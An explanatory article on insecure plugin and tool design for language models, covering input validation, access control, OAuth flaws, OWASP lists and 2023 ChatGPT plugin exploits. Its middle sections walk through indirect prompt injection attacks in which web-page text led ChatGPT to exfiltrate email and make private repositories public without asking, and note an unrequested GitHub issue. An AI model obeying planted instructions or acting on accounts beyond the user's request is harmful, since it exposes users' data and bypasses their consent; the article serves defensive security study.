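# Insecure plugin design in language model tool use: input validation failures and overly broad access controls

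## What a plugin does and where its design can fail

A language model by itself produces only text. A plugin is software that connects the model to an outside system, so that some of that text triggers actions such as searching a mailbox, querying a database or changing a file. Each plugin offers one or more tools, each of which is a single function with a name, a description and a set of parameters. Vendors also call plugins extensions, connectors, skills or actions.

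Plugin design fails in two main ways. A plugin may fail to validate its input, passing on whatever the model sends without checking that its type, form and value are allowed. It may also hold or grant more access than its task needs, so that one bad request can affect far more than the user's intended task. The two faults often occur together, and the breadth of access usually determines how much harm an unchecked input can do.

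OpenAI began a limited release of plugins for ChatGPT in March 2023. A developer built a web service and published a manifest, a short file describing the service and how to call it (OpenAI, *ChatGPT plugins*, 2023). In November 2023 OpenAI used the same idea in GPTs, customised versions of ChatGPT whose builders can attach outside services as "actions", and in 2024 it closed the original plugins. Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 as an open standard for connecting AI applications to tools. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) calls it the de facto standard.

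In MCP, a server is the program that offers the tools, and a client is the part of the AI application that connects to it. The two exchange structured messages, either on the user's computer or over the internet. A server that a website opens to AI assistants is still an ordinary web service. PortSwigger's *MCP server vulnerabilities*, a tutorial from a maker of security testing software, stresses that such a server accepts requests from any program that can send them, not just AI assistants.

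### One tool call, step by step

Mailroom, an invented plugin, has three tools: `search_messages`, `read_message` and `send_message`. Dana, an office manager, asks her AI assistant to summarise this week's emails about the Lisbon lease and send the summary to her colleague Priya.

1. The assistant's application gives the model Dana's request together with a list of the available tools. Under MCP the client obtains that list from the server, and each tool arrives with a description in ordinary language and a schema, a formal statement of which parameters it takes. The earliest check can stand here, since a tool that the model never sees is one it is unlikely to call. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the July 2026 specification, lets a server list only the tools that the caller's permissions cover.

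2. The model picks a tool and writes the arguments. It searches the mailbox, reads three messages, and then produces this:

```json
{
  "name": "send_message",
  "arguments": {
    "to": "priya.nair@example.com",
    "subject": "Lisbon lease: this week",
    "body": "The landlord accepts a March start. Two points are open..."
  }
}
```

3. So far this is only text, and no email has left the building. The application can stop here, show Dana the recipient and the body, and wait for her approval. The MCP specification recommends such a confirmation for sensitive operations but does not require it.

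4. Mailroom's own code receives the call, and input validation belongs at this point. Is `to` a single email address, or a list of five hundred? Does the subject line contain a hidden line break that the mail system would read as the start of a new header? Has an extra parameter turned up, such as a blind copy, that the tool never offered? On this the specification is strict: servers must validate all tool inputs. When a value fails, the server can return an error that the model reads and uses to try again.

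5. Mailroom then has to settle whether this caller may do this thing, which is access control. Suppose the model had asked to read message `msg_48213`. That identifier may be perfectly well formed and still belong to somebody else's mailbox. The specification's advice on identifiers of a similar kind, those that a server issues to keep track of work between calls, is to verify the caller's authorization on every call, because knowing a name should not amount to having permission.

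6. Mailroom passes the request to its backend, the system that does the actual work. Here that is Dana's mail provider. Mailroom attaches an access token, a credential that lets it act in her account, and the provider can check that the token is valid and that it covers sending. The provider knows nothing of the conversation. What reaches it is a properly authorised request from Dana's account.

7. The result travels back through the plugin to the model, which either answers Dana or makes another call. For `send_message` the result is a short confirmation. For `read_message` it is the full text of an email that somebody else wrote. A check can stand on this return path too, and the specification requires servers to sanitize what their tools send back.

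The schema in the first step describes the arguments the model should send but does not enforce them. Unless code in the application or the server checks the actual arguments against it, a wrong type or an extra parameter will get through. The server needs this check even if the application has one, because an attacker may bypass the AI assistant and send requests to the server directly.

### Why a plugin cannot trust the model's arguments

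Before the model wrote Priya's address, it had read Dana's request, the tool descriptions and three emails as one body of text. Models can't reliably separate material to summarise from instructions to follow, so anyone who can add to that text, including anyone who emails Dana, has some influence over the arguments the model writes.

Indirect prompt injection is the planting of instructions in content that a model will read. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) describes the manipulation as arriving through an external source, whereas direct injection comes from the person typing to the model. If one of the lease emails contained a passage asking AI assistants to forward the thread to an outside address, the model might write a `send_message` call with that address in the `to` field, even though Dana had typed nothing unusual.

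Shen and colleagues observe that an attacker of this sort can steer an agent "without ever touching application code", and they are half right to call the result a new class of attack with no direct equivalent in classical software security. Web developers have treated form input as hostile for decades, and a plugin that checks its arguments follows the same rule. Coalition for Secure AI's *Model Context Protocol Security* (2026), an industry paper, separates traditional threats that AI and MCP amplify from novel ones, and most of the faults in plugin code are traditional. The difference is that the hostile text now arrives through a component that acts with the user's authority, and the plugin has no obvious sign that it came from anyone other than the user.

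Before the 2023 launch, OpenAI's testers found that plugins released without safeguards could carry out sophisticated prompt injection and send fraudulent emails. Even without an attacker, a model can invent an address or confuse two people called Priya, and so pass the plugin the same kind of wrong argument that an attack would.

The forwarding example also shows the limit of input validation. The outsider's address is a valid email address of the right type and length, with no forbidden characters, so it passes every check on form. Validation protects the backend from injection, in which it interprets an argument as a command, but does little against a well-formed request for the wrong action. Preventing that requires limiting what the plugin may do or having someone review the request before it runs.

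### OWASP's definition and its five examples

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, publishes widely used lists of security risks. Its 2023 list for applications built on large language models (LLMs) included "Insecure Plugin Design" as entry *LLM07*. According to OWASP, the model calls plugins automatically while a user interacts with it, and the application has no control over their execution. Plugins are likely to accept "free-text inputs from the model with no validation or type checking", partly to get around limits on how much text a model can handle. An attacker can therefore construct a malicious request, with consequences up to remote code execution, where the attacker's own commands run on the plugin's machine. OWASP adds that the harm often depends on weak access control, such as when a plugin treats every input as coming from the end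 user.

OWASP gives five common examples and does not sort them. Three are faults of input validation:

- The plugin takes all its parameters in a single text field. If Mailroom had one field called `request`, holding a sentence such as "send the summary to Priya and copy her manager", there would be no separate recipient for the code to check.
- The plugin accepts configuration strings that can override its settings. A Mailroom that let the model supply the mail server's connection details could end up connected to a different server. OWASP's own scenario has a plugin that searches a store of documents, where an attacker alters the connection string and reads stores belonging to others.
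- The plugin accepts raw SQL (the standard language for querying databases) or other program statements in place of parameters. If `search_messages` took a finished database query and not a sender and a date range, whatever the query language can do would be open to the model, possibly including deletion.

The other two are faults of access control:

- The plugin authenticates without explicit authorization to that particular plugin. Authentication establishes who somebody is, authorization what they may do. Here Dana's login to the assistant would count as permission for Mailroom, and for every other plugin she has installed, to act in her name.
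- The plugin treats everything from the model as the user's own words and carries out any requested action with no further authorization. This is the forwarding example again.

In the last one, the missing step is a decision about permission, which checking the input's form cannot replace. It could still arguably go in either group, since it concerns where an input came from. One of OWASP's attack scenarios depends on both kinds of fault. An attacker uses indirect prompt injection against a code management plugin with no input validation and weak access control, transfers ownership of the user's repositories, and locks the user out.

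### Three neighbouring problems

Prompt injection is a way of influencing the model, while insecure plugin design is a weakness in the tools the model calls, and either can exist without the other. A model with no plugins can follow an injected instruction and do nothing worse than give a misleading answer. A plugin that runs raw SQL is dangerous even without prompt injection, because a user can openly request a harmful query or the model can produce one by mistake. Most serious cases combine the two, with an injection supplying a harmful argument and the plugin accepting it.

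Excessive agency is harder to distinguish from insecure plugin design. OWASP's 2023 list gave it a separate entry, *LLM08*, which covers damaging actions that follow from unexpected or ambiguous model output, whatever caused that output. It traces these actions to excessive functionality, permissions or autonomy. The plugin entry is about how a developer builds the plugin, while *LLM08* is about how much the whole application lets the model do. An assistant that only needs to summarise has excessive agency if a company gives it a `send_message` tool, even if the tool's code has no flaws. The two entries overlap on permissions.

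A malicious plugin is a separate problem because its author is the attacker. The code may work exactly as intended, and better validation would not help the person who installed it. In 2023, OWASP covered the use of third-party plugins under supply chain vulnerabilities and limited its plugin design entry to plugins built in good faith.

### Where later OWASP lists put these faults

OWASP's 2025 list dropped the "Insecure Plugin Design" entry after one edition, and the faults reappear mainly in *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*. One of its examples is an extension that is meant to run a single shell command (an instruction typed to the operating system) but fails to block others, which is an input validation fault. Another is an extension that only needs to read data but connects to the database with an identity that can also insert, update and delete. When it announced the list, OWASP (2024)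 said it had expanded the excessive agency entry because designs that give models more autonomy were increasingly being used.

OWASP has since published a new edition of the LLM list and two specialised lists. One covers agentic applications, in which a model plans and acts over many steps. It came out in December 2025, and Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) introduced it in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*. The other covers MCP, and OWASP still labels it a beta. The table matches the two kinds of fault with the entries whose descriptions fit them best.

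| OWASP list | Input validation faults | Access control faults |
|---|---|---|
| LLM applications, 2023 | Insecure Plugin Design (LLM07) | Insecure Plugin Design (LLM07), Excessive Agency (LLM08) |
| LLM applications, 2025 | Excessive Agency (LLM06), Improper Output Handling (LLM05) | Excessive Agency (LLM06) |
| Agentic applications, December 2025 | Tool Misuse (ASI02), Unexpected Code Execution (ASI05) | Tool Misuse (ASI02), Identity & Privilege Abuse (ASI03) |
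| MCP, beta | Command Injection & Execution (MCP05) | Privilege Escalation via Scope Creep (MCP02), Insufficient Authentication & Authorization (MCP07) |
| LLM applications, 2026 | Excessive Agency (LLM03), Improper Output Handling (LLM10) | Excessive Agency (LLM03) |

Improper output handling appears because a tool call's arguments are model output, and that entry concerns output that other software uses without adequate checking. Tool misuse appears in both columns of the agentic list. Sotiropoulos gives the example of a tool that accepts commands in ordinary language, such as an order to clean out old items. An attacker gets the agent to treat valid records as old and delete them, then to email the data to an outside address. The vague free-text input is OWASP's first example from 2023, and the agent's existing permissions allow both the deletion and the email.

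Excessive agency rose from sixth place to third in the 2026 edition of the OWASP LLM Top 10. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's summary, this was the first edition to check the community's vote against recorded incidents. Public vulnerability databases supplied 7,714 incidents, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. The vote still accounts for three quarters of the ranking. The rise is some evidence that harm is occurring where models can act, but the category is much wider than plugin design, so the ranking doesn't show how common plugin faults are.

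### The confused deputy and least privilege

Mailroom is an example of a confused deputy, a program with legitimate authority that someone without that authority tricks into using it on their behalf. Norm Hardy introduced the term in 1988 with a story about a compiler that had permission to write to a system billing file. The compiler also let users name a file for its debugging output. When one user named the billing file, the compiler used its own permission to overwrite it, which the user could not have done directly.

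Mailroom is in the same position as the compiler. It can access Dana's account, and it receives arguments containing the words of the stranger who wrote the lease email, who has no such access. Authority can also pass unintentionally between programs. Sotiropoulos describes a hypothetical developer's assistant that holds a powerful token for GitHub, the code hosting service. During a handover, a less privileged agent accidentally receives the token, and an attacker sends that agent a crafted request that makes a private repository public.

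A plugin with too much access can also expose one user's data to another. OWASP's 2025 entry describes an extension that should read only the current user's documents but connects to the document store through a privileged account with access to everyone's files. The store can't distinguish between users when all requests come through that account, so the extension's own code has to keep their documents separate, and one mistake in that code can expose them all.

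Least privilege means giving a component only the access its task needs. It limits what a confused program can do, though it doesn't prevent the confusion. OWASP's example is a mailbox assistant, much like Mailroom, that summarises incoming mail. Such an assistant needs to read mail but not send it, so a read-only token would stop the forwarding attack even if the attacker had completely fooled the model.

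Dana's request is harder to handle because she did ask for an email to be sent. Mailroom can do her task without permission to delete messages, but not without permission to send them. A narrower rule, such as sending only to addresses inside the company, would allow Priya's summary and block email to the outsider. The mail provider may not offer a permission that specific, in which case Mailroom's own code has to enforce the rule. Least privilege is easy to apply when tasks are narrow and gets harder as assistants become more general, which is a fair part of why plugins so often have broad access.

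### How a plugin gets access to an account

Mailroom gets its token through OAuth, a standard that lets a user authorize one service to act in their account on another without giving it their password. The usual sequence has six steps.

1. Mailroom sends Dana's browser to the mail provider with a request. The request names Mailroom, the access it wants, and the web address to which the browser should return afterwards.
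2. The provider makes sure that Dana is logged in, shows her which application is asking for what, and waits for her consent.
3. Once she approves, the provider creates an authorization code, a short-lived string that works only once and stands for her approval.
4. The provider sends the browser, carrying the code, to the redirect address (`redirect_uri` in the technical documents). Whoever controls that address receives the code, so the provider should accept only addresses that Mailroom registered in advance.
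5. Mailroom sends the code directly to the provider and gets an access token in exchange. In most systems the token works for anyone who holds it, much like cash.
6. Mailroom attaches the token to each later request. The token has a scope, the list of actions it permits, and the provider should refuse anything outside it. A scope of "read mail" would make `send_message` fail at the provider even if Mailroom's code and the model both attempted it.

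Two more values protect the part of this sequence where the code passes through a browser. The first is called state. Mailroom generates an unpredictable value, ties it to Dana's browser session and includes it in the request. The provider returns it unchanged with the code, and Mailroom accepts the code only if the value matches the one it stored for that session. Without this check, an attacker could start the process with their own account, stop before the last step, and get Dana's browser to deliver the attacker's code. Mailroom would then link Dana's session to the attacker's account, and the attacker might be able to see whatever she did there next.

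The second is PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange), which ties the code to the application that began the request. Before sending the browser to the provider, Mailroom generates a random secret and includes only a hash of it in the request. Nobody can practically recover the secret from the hash. When Mailroom later exchanges the code for a token, it must send the secret itself, which the provider hashes and compares with the hash it received earlier. A thief who intercepts the code on its way through the browser can't use it without the secret. However, PKCE gives no protection if the attacker's own application began the request, because the attacker then has the secret.

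## ChatGPT plugins that followed instructions from web pages

State and PKCE protect the step in which a plugin obtains its access token, but they don't control who prompts the plugin to use that token afterwards. In 2023 Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who writes the blog Embrace The Red, showed that the author of any web page ChatGPT opened could prompt its use. His two best-known attacks were demonstrations on real plugins and had no real victims.

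### Email sent out through WebPilot and Zapier

WebPilot was a browsing plugin. Given a web address, it fetched the page and returned the text to ChatGPT. Zapier, an automation service, offered a plugin that could read a user's email and work with Google Drive and Slack once the user had granted access through OAuth. Plenty of people could have had a good reason to enable both. According to Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT Plugin Exploit Explained*, the attack ran like this:

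1. The attacker places instructions on a web page. The attacker need not own the page, since anyone who can add text to it, for example in a comment, can do the same.
2. The user asks ChatGPT to read the page, and WebPilot fetches it.
3. ChatGPT follows the instructions as if they were the user's. It calls Zapier, retrieves the latest email and writes a short summary.
4. ChatGPT encodes the summary so that it can form part of a web address, and adds it to the end of an address on the attacker's server.
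5. ChatGPT calls WebPilot again to open that address. The request itself delivers the summary to the attacker.

In *Let ChatGPT visit a website and have your email stolen* (May 2023), the software developer Simon Willison described the first working demonstration he had seen of prompt injection extracting private data through ChatGPT's plugins.

WebPilot brought in the hostile text and sent the data out, while Zapier had access to the mailbox. No confirmation step let the user object before text from WebPilot led to a call to Zapier. Stricter input validation would not have helped, because the request to Zapier and the attacker's web address were both well formed.

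Rehberger had first noticed the weakness in a harmless form, when text on a web page caused ChatGPT to search for flights through Expedia's plugin. He then looked for a plugin with enough access for the same trick to do serious harm.

### Cross plugin request forgery

Rehberger named the attack cross plugin request forgery, after cross-site request forgery (CSRF), an old attack on websites. When someone logs in to a website, the site gives the browser a cookie, a small piece of data that identifies the session. Browsers traditionally attached that cookie to every later request to the site, even when a page on a different site triggered the request. A hostile page could therefore use a visitor's browser as a confused deputy, making it change the firewall settings on the visitor's home router, which would treat the request as the owner's.

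With plugins, ChatGPT takes the browser's place. Text from one plugin prompts ChatGPT to call another, which acts with the access the user granted earlier.

Browsers normally stop one site from reading another site's response, so a forged request can change data but usually can't return any to the attacker. Web developers have therefore concentrated on protecting requests that change data. ChatGPT had no such barrier between plugins, because the results from every plugin entered the same conversation and the model could copy them into its next call. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Removes the "Chat with Code" Plugin From Store* makes this point about read operations. In the email attack, both harmful calls, fetching an email and opening a web page, were reads that changed nothing in the user's accounts.

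The standard defense against CSRF doesn't work for plugins either. A website puts an unpredictable value in its own forms and rejects any request that lacks it, which works because a hostile page can't see the value. OAuth's state value relies on the same idea. With plugins, the same model writes both the genuine and the forged calls, so it could include any secret the plugin gave it in either. The plugin needs evidence of the user's wishes that doesn't pass through the model.

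### Private code made public through Chat with Code

The Chat with Code plugin connected ChatGPT to a user's GitHub account. In Embrace The Red's *Plugin Vulnerabilities*, Rehberger described a demonstration in which instructions on a web page led ChatGPT to make all of the user's private repositories public. The same access would have let a page create repositories and steal private code. Rehberger also published a milder page that people could try at their own risk. It created one repository and added an issue (an entry in a project's list of tasks and bugs) to every private repository.

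WebPilot again brought in the page's text, and this time Chat with Code had the authority to act on it. It changed who could see all of a user's private repositories without asking the user first. Besides lacking that check, the plugin had overly broad access. Someone who wants to discuss code with ChatGPT needs the plugin to read the code and perhaps edit it, but few such tasks require changing the visibility of every repository at once. If the plugin had not offered that function, the page's instructions could not have triggered it.

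The attack may not have needed a separate browsing plugin. Rehberger suspected that Chat with Code could both read the instructions, for example in a file or issue, and carry them out, though he was still exploring this when he wrote. Researchers later demonstrated this route against GitHub's MCP server.

### A store rule that OpenAI did not enforce

By the time of the second demonstration, OpenAI had stated in its guidance that it would reject plugins that acted without the user's confirmation, but Chat with Code was still in the store. To look for other plugins that might be at risk, Rehberger downloaded the descriptions of all 445 approved plugins. He found that 51 used OAuth, which he treated as a sign that a plugin probably acted for the user in another account. In a sample of these, he found more that were vulnerable to cross plugin request forgery, with consequences that included exposing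 personal data and running code on remote machines.

All 51 plugins have delegated access, but that doesn't prove they are flawed. Rehberger's work supports the conclusion that Chat with Code was not the only case, but it doesn't show how common such cases were because he doesn't give the size of his sample.

He had contacted OpenAI about these problems at least four times, with little or no response. Some plugin developers didn't answer his emails, and some of the contact links in the store didn't work. Then a Reddit user reported that ChatGPT had created a GitHub issue nobody had requested, in a conversation where Chat with Code and another plugin, Link Reader, were enabled. This was apparently an accident, with no attacker involved. The story reached the front page of Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, and a few hours later OpenAI removed Chat with Code for breaking the confirmation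 rule. The timing suggests that OpenAI was responding to the publicity rather than to the earlier private reports. Embrace The Red noted that other plugins remained vulnerable.

### Why Zapier put its confirmation outside the chat

Zapier responded quickly to the first demonstration by requiring what Embrace The Red calls an authenticated confirmation. Someone whose identity Zapier has checked must approve the action, so the model cannot approve it by producing a reply or opening a link.

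A confirmation inside the chat is weaker because it relies on the model to ask the question and handle the answer, and the attacker has already misled the model. The instructions in both demonstrations included a line saying that ChatGPT did not need to ask for permission, and a model that has followed the rest of the injected text may well follow that line too. It might also ask for permission but describe the action misleadingly. If the user approves an action by opening a link, the attacker can have ChatGPT open the link through the browsing plugin.

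Whether a confirmation step works depends more on which software controls it than on where it appears on the screen. It fails if it is only a message in the conversation. If the application's own code displays a button with the actual recipient and text from the tool call, that button can be in the chat window and still be outside the model's control.

Zapier later made its own check optional for actions used inside GPTs, according to a thread in Zapier Community's *Zapier AI Actions in ChatGPT* (2025). These actions ran without a Zapier preview unless the user ticked a box asking for one. A user in the same thread complained that ChatGPT still displayed its own confirmation and that there seemed to be no way to turn it off. A forum thread is weak evidence, but it is consistent with a broader shift in responsibility for confirming actions from the plugin to the platform.

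### What a study of 268 plugins found

Rehberger picked out plugins that looked dangerous. Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner (2023) studied the store more systematically that same summer in *LLM Platform Security*. They began with a list of ways platforms, plugins and users could harm one another, drawn partly from earlier research on phones, browsers and smart homes. They then downloaded the manifests and interface specifications of 268 plugins available on 6 June 2023, added those of a few later plugins, and read them by hand. When a plugin seemed capable of a harm on the list, they installed it and tried the relevant function. They revised the list based on what they found and repeated the process until the end of July.

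| What an attacker could aim to do | Plugins showing the capability |
|---|---|
| Manipulate users, for example through misleading recommendations | 37 |
| Harvest user data | 35 |
| Take over a user's account on another service | 27 |
| Capture all requests on a topic | 14 |
| Capture requests meant for another plugin | 12 |
| Take over the ChatGPT session | 6 |
| Take over the user's machine | 2 |

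These figures cover potential risks, and Iqbal and his co-authors did not attack any plugin. They stress that a risky capability could come from a bug or a poorly defined interface as easily as from bad intent. A plugin that legitimately manages a user's servers, for instance, could also take them over. Two plugins of that sort, AutoInfra1 and ChatSSHPlug, asked for server access directly in the chat, and ChatSSHPlug requested the user's password or private key.

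Several of the examples explain why Rehberger's attacks worked. The description of AMZPRO, a plugin for writing Amazon product descriptions, included an instruction that ChatGPT should always reply in English. When AMZPRO was enabled but not in use, ChatGPT answered an Urdu question in English and kept replying in English for the rest of the session. The effect was trivial, but it means that text from one plugin could control ChatGPT's replies in a conversation unrelated to that plugin. Another plugin, AI Agents, returned a field of instructions for ChatGPT along with its data. OpenAI's policy prohibited this, but the plugin was still in the store.

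ChatGPT also sent plugins more data than users intended. A plugin called Magic included a note that ChatGPT did not need to ask for personal details such as a name or email address, but the note did not cover details ChatGPT already had. The researchers typed in a name, an email address, a date of birth and some health problems, then asked for help with travel, and ChatGPT sent all of it to Magic.

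OpenAI thanked the researchers and replied that the issues posed no security risk to the platform. The researchers answered that the issues put users, plugins and the platform at risk. At least one plugin vendor told the researchers that it had also reported its problem to OpenAI, because only OpenAI could fix it. The vendor said OpenAI had not fixed it.

Iqbal and colleagues proposed that platforms enforce permissions on plugins, as phones do on apps, and run each plugin in isolation, with a defined procedure for passing information between them. Isolation would have blocked the path from WebPilot to Zapier, but it would also have limited the ability to combine plugins in one conversation, which OpenAI promoted as a benefit. The study describes a store that closed in 2024, so its counts are out of date, but shared context is also a problem in later systems that put several tools into one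 conversation.

### What ChatGPT and Claude ask in 2026

Both products can now ask the user before a connected service acts, but neither always does. (OpenAI now calls the connection to an outside service an app, and uses "plugin" for a package that may contain apps.) OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists options ranging from "Always ask", which covers reading as well as making changes, to "Allow all actions", which is available only for some apps and accounts. By default, according to OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT allows low-risk actions automatically, while sensitive ones may need approval or fail.

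OpenAI lists changing sharing settings among the actions that can require extra review, so ChatGPT would probably ask before making repositories public today, or refuse. It is less clear whether reading the latest email would trigger a review. OpenAI mentions actions that expose sensitive information, but its examples concern sending, changing, buying and sharing, and even the stricter "Allow read actions" setting lets ChatGPT read without asking. ChatGPT might therefore carry out the first half of the Zapier attack without asking the user. The defence would then depend on stopping the data from leaving, and OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* (2026) lists protections against data leaving in web addresses.

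That paper, written for business customers, also states that ChatGPT requires confirmation for every external write action. This is hard to reconcile with the looser settings that administrators can choose, one of which asks for confirmation only before important or potentially sensitive actions. A more useful feature against forgery lets administrators restrict a tool's arguments, such as by limiting an email's recipients to approved domains, a rule that Mailroom also needed. For financial transactions, OpenAI has returned to something close to Zapier's 2023 fix. The user must confirm each transaction in a process that the financial provider controls, even if they have already saved a permission.

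According to Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors*, Claude by default asks for approval before it sends, replies to or forwards an email, except in Auto mode. In Auto mode, it can take these actions without asking unless an automated check flags them or the user's organisation requires approval, and Anthropic warns that the check can miss risky actions. An update of 22 October 2026 to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that Auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Many users who never change the setting will therefore have an automated check decide whether an email is sent, instead of being asked themselves. Owners of Team and Enterprise accounts can block individual tools, so that Claude can search and summarise mail but never send it.

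### Who should have stopped the attacks

The user is the least to blame. Someone who had enabled WebPilot and Zapier and asked for a summary of a page had done nothing reckless, and the hostile text could have been anywhere on that page. According to Iqbal and colleagues, ChatGPT and the plugins communicated between servers, and the user saw only the end result. A cautious user could have avoided enabling the two plugins together, but that meant giving up the combination OpenAI was promoting. Users are a useful safeguard only when they are asked about a particular action before it happens.

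Plugin developers could do more, as Zapier showed by fixing its side without waiting for OpenAI. A developer who holds a token for somebody's mailbox knows which actions are dangerous and can refuse to perform them on the model's request alone. WebPilot's developers had fewer options because their plugin existed to fetch pages. A fix by one developer also protects only that developer's users, so Zapier's confirmation step did nothing for people using Chat with Code.

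OpenAI was in the best position to act, because only its platform handled both the web page text and the plugin call that followed. A plugin receiving a request could not detect that a stranger's web page had just entered the conversation. ChatGPT's software might not have been able to determine how much damage a given function could do, but a crude rule would have covered both demonstrations. After outside text arrived, it could have asked the user before calling any plugin with access to an account. Embrace The Red proposed something similar, that no plugin should be able to invoke another by default. Asking first would have meant more interruptions, many of them for harmless requests.

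That makes OpenAI chiefly responsible for the path between plugins, but it doesn't excuse the developers of the plugins at the end of that path. Chat with Code's developer released a tool that could expose all of a user's private repositories without asking the user, and OpenAI broke its own rule by listing it.

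## Account takeovers through ChatGPT plugin logins

Rehberger's demonstrations worked only if ChatGPT followed text written by a stranger. In the same summer of 2023, researchers at Salt Labs, part of the security company Salt Security, found three flaws that an attacker could exploit without manipulating the model. All three concerned the login that connects a plugin to a user's account. *Security Flaws within ChatGPT Ecosystem Allowed Access to Accounts On Third-Party Websites* (Carmel, 2024) described the flaws in March 2024, after OpenAI and the two other companies involved had fixed them.

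### Two logins behind one plugin

AskTheCode was a plugin that answered questions about a user's code on GitHub. It depended on two separate OAuth authorizations. One gave AskTheCode access to the user's GitHub repositories, much as Mailroom gets access to Dana's mailbox. The other gave ChatGPT access to the user's AskTheCode account. In that second authorization, AskTheCode was responsible, as Dana's mail provider is with Mailroom, for establishing who the user was, issuing an authorization code and sending the code to the right address.

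AskTheCode accounts stored users' GitHub credentials, so anyone who took over an account could read that user's private repositories without knowing their GitHub password.

Large companies such as Google usually run this side of OAuth. With ChatGPT plugins, any developer whose plugin needed user accounts had to run it, and some did it badly.

### PluginLab gave a code to anyone who asked

PluginLab was a framework for building ChatGPT plugins, and dozens of plugins used it, including AskTheCode. During installation, the user's browser requested an authorization code from PluginLab and sent a member ID to indicate whose account the code was for. In OAuth, the provider identifies the user before issuing a code. PluginLab skipped this step and returned a code for any member ID it received, without checking that the person at the browser was logged in as that member.

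Carmel describes the attack in four steps:

1. The attacker works out the victim's member ID from the victim's email address.
2. The attacker starts installing AskTheCode in their own ChatGPT account and replaces their own member ID with the victim's when the browser asks for a code.
3. PluginLab returns a code for the victim's account, and the attacker passes it to ChatGPT.
4. ChatGPT exchanges the code. The attacker can now ask it to list the victim's private repositories and read files from them.

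The attack worked on anyone who had connected AskTheCode to GitHub, without the victim clicking anything. State and PKCE would not have stopped it, because the attacker carried out the whole login process and so had every value that those checks compare.

The member ID was the SHA-1 hash of the user's email address. SHA-1 is a public function that turns any text into a string of 40 characters. It uses no secret key and always gives the same output for the same input, so anyone who knows Priya's email address can calculate her member ID in a fraction of a second. Email addresses are rarely secret, and programmers' addresses often appear in the public history of their code. A developer might mistake the hash for a secret because it looks random and nobody can run the function backwards to recover the text. However, someone who had only the hash could still identify its owner by hashing a long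 list of likely addresses and looking for a match. A stronger hash function would have had the same problem.

Random member IDs would have been impossible to calculate but would not have stopped the attack, because another part of PluginLab's service returned the member ID for any email address submitted to it. Carmel could see no reason for this. A member ID, like a message identifier in Mailroom, should never have served as proof of permission.

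The proper fix is to take the user's identity from an authenticated session and refuse to issue a code for anyone else. According to Carmel, PluginLab fixed the problem quickly and completely, though neither describes the change. The fault was in the shared framework and exposed every plugin built on it, so one repair could protect them all. How much an attacker could read depended on AskTheCode's access. A token limited to the repositories a user wanted to discuss would have exposed only those.

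### A link that installed the attacker's plugin

OpenAI's own mistake was on ChatGPT's side of the login. After a user approved a plugin, the plugin sent the browser back to ChatGPT with a code, and ChatGPT completed the installation. ChatGPT should have accepted the code only from a user who had started that installation. The state value is meant to ensure this, but the one ChatGPT used wasn't random, so an attacker could guess it.

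An attacker could therefore create a plugin, begin installing it, obtain a code for their own account with the plugin, and stop before the last step. They could then send someone else the link that completed the installation. The link led to OpenAI's real website, so even a careful user would have seen nothing wrong with the address. The trade publication SC Media notes that if the victim was logged in to ChatGPT, one click installed the plugin with no confirmation.

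This gave the attacker a way to read the victim's conversations, though not control of the victim's ChatGPT account. A plugin's description influences when ChatGPT calls it, and Carmel says an attacker could write a description that led ChatGPT to send the plugin almost everything the user typed, including any passwords. Carmel adds that many developers don't block this kind of attack because they see no harm in logging a victim in to the attacker's account.

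An unpredictable state value tied to the user's session fixes the flaw. Yaniv Balmas, who led research at Salt Labs, said OpenAI had since fixed the guessable value, according to TechTarget's *Researchers warn devs of vulnerabilities in ChatGPT plugins*. A confirmation screen before installation would have given users a second chance to notice an installation they hadn't requested.

### Kesem AI sent codes to any address

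Charts by Kesem AI was a plugin with its own login page. ChatGPT's request to that page included a redirect address where Kesem AI should send the authorization code. Kesem AI did not check that this address was the one it expected, so an attacker could take an ordinary login link, replace the redirect address with one on their own server, and send the link to a victim. When the victim clicked it, Kesem AI sent the code for the victim's account to the attacker, who could use it to connect that account to their own ChatGPT.

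This attack also required only one click on a link that began with a genuine domain. PKCE would not have prevented it, because the attacker had prepared the request.

Kesem AI needed to compare the whole redirect address with a registered one and reject any mismatch. Carmel found other plugins that did not check the address at all, and some that checked only the domain. Checking only the domain was not safe because all ChatGPT plugins had redirect addresses on the same OpenAI domain, and part of the path identified the plugin. An attacker could keep the domain and substitute the identifier of a malicious plugin, which would then receive the code.

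Carmel thought that OpenAI shared the blame, because its instructions covered how to build the login but put little emphasis on securing it. Daniel Kennedy, an analyst at 451 Research, was less alarmed and told TechTarget that redirect manipulation was "sort of a well-trod problem" of the kind that accompanies any new technology. Kennedy is right that the problem was already well known, but that makes the thin instructions harder to excuse, since OpenAI was asking many small developers to run a login service.

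### No sign of real attacks

Salt Security (2024) reported no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaws, and PluginLab said its own investigation had found no compromised user data. These statements are hard to assess because neither company explains what records it examined. A forged request to PluginLab would have looked much like a normal installation, but with a different member ID.

Salt Labs discovered the ChatGPT flaw on 25 June 2023 and reported it on 10 July, then reported the other two flaws that September. By the time it published its findings, custom GPTs were replacing plugins. Carmel praised the GPTs for warning users whenever ChatGPT sent data to an outside service. Balmas called them "better secured than plugins, but definitely not hermetic" and said that Salt had found flaws in them too.

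### Linking the wrong accounts on 24 of 25 platforms

ChatGPT with plugins was an integration platform, a service that connects to a user's accounts elsewhere and acts in them. Others include Amazon Alexa and Microsoft Power Automate, which automates office tasks. In *One Hack to Rule Them All*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2024) reported tests of 25 platforms, including two language model platforms with plugins. They found 24 vulnerable, 19 of them to an attack that needed only one click on a link. The researchers picked major platforms, so the result isn't an estimate for integration platforms in general. Large developers made these mistakes too, including Microsoft, Google and Amazon.

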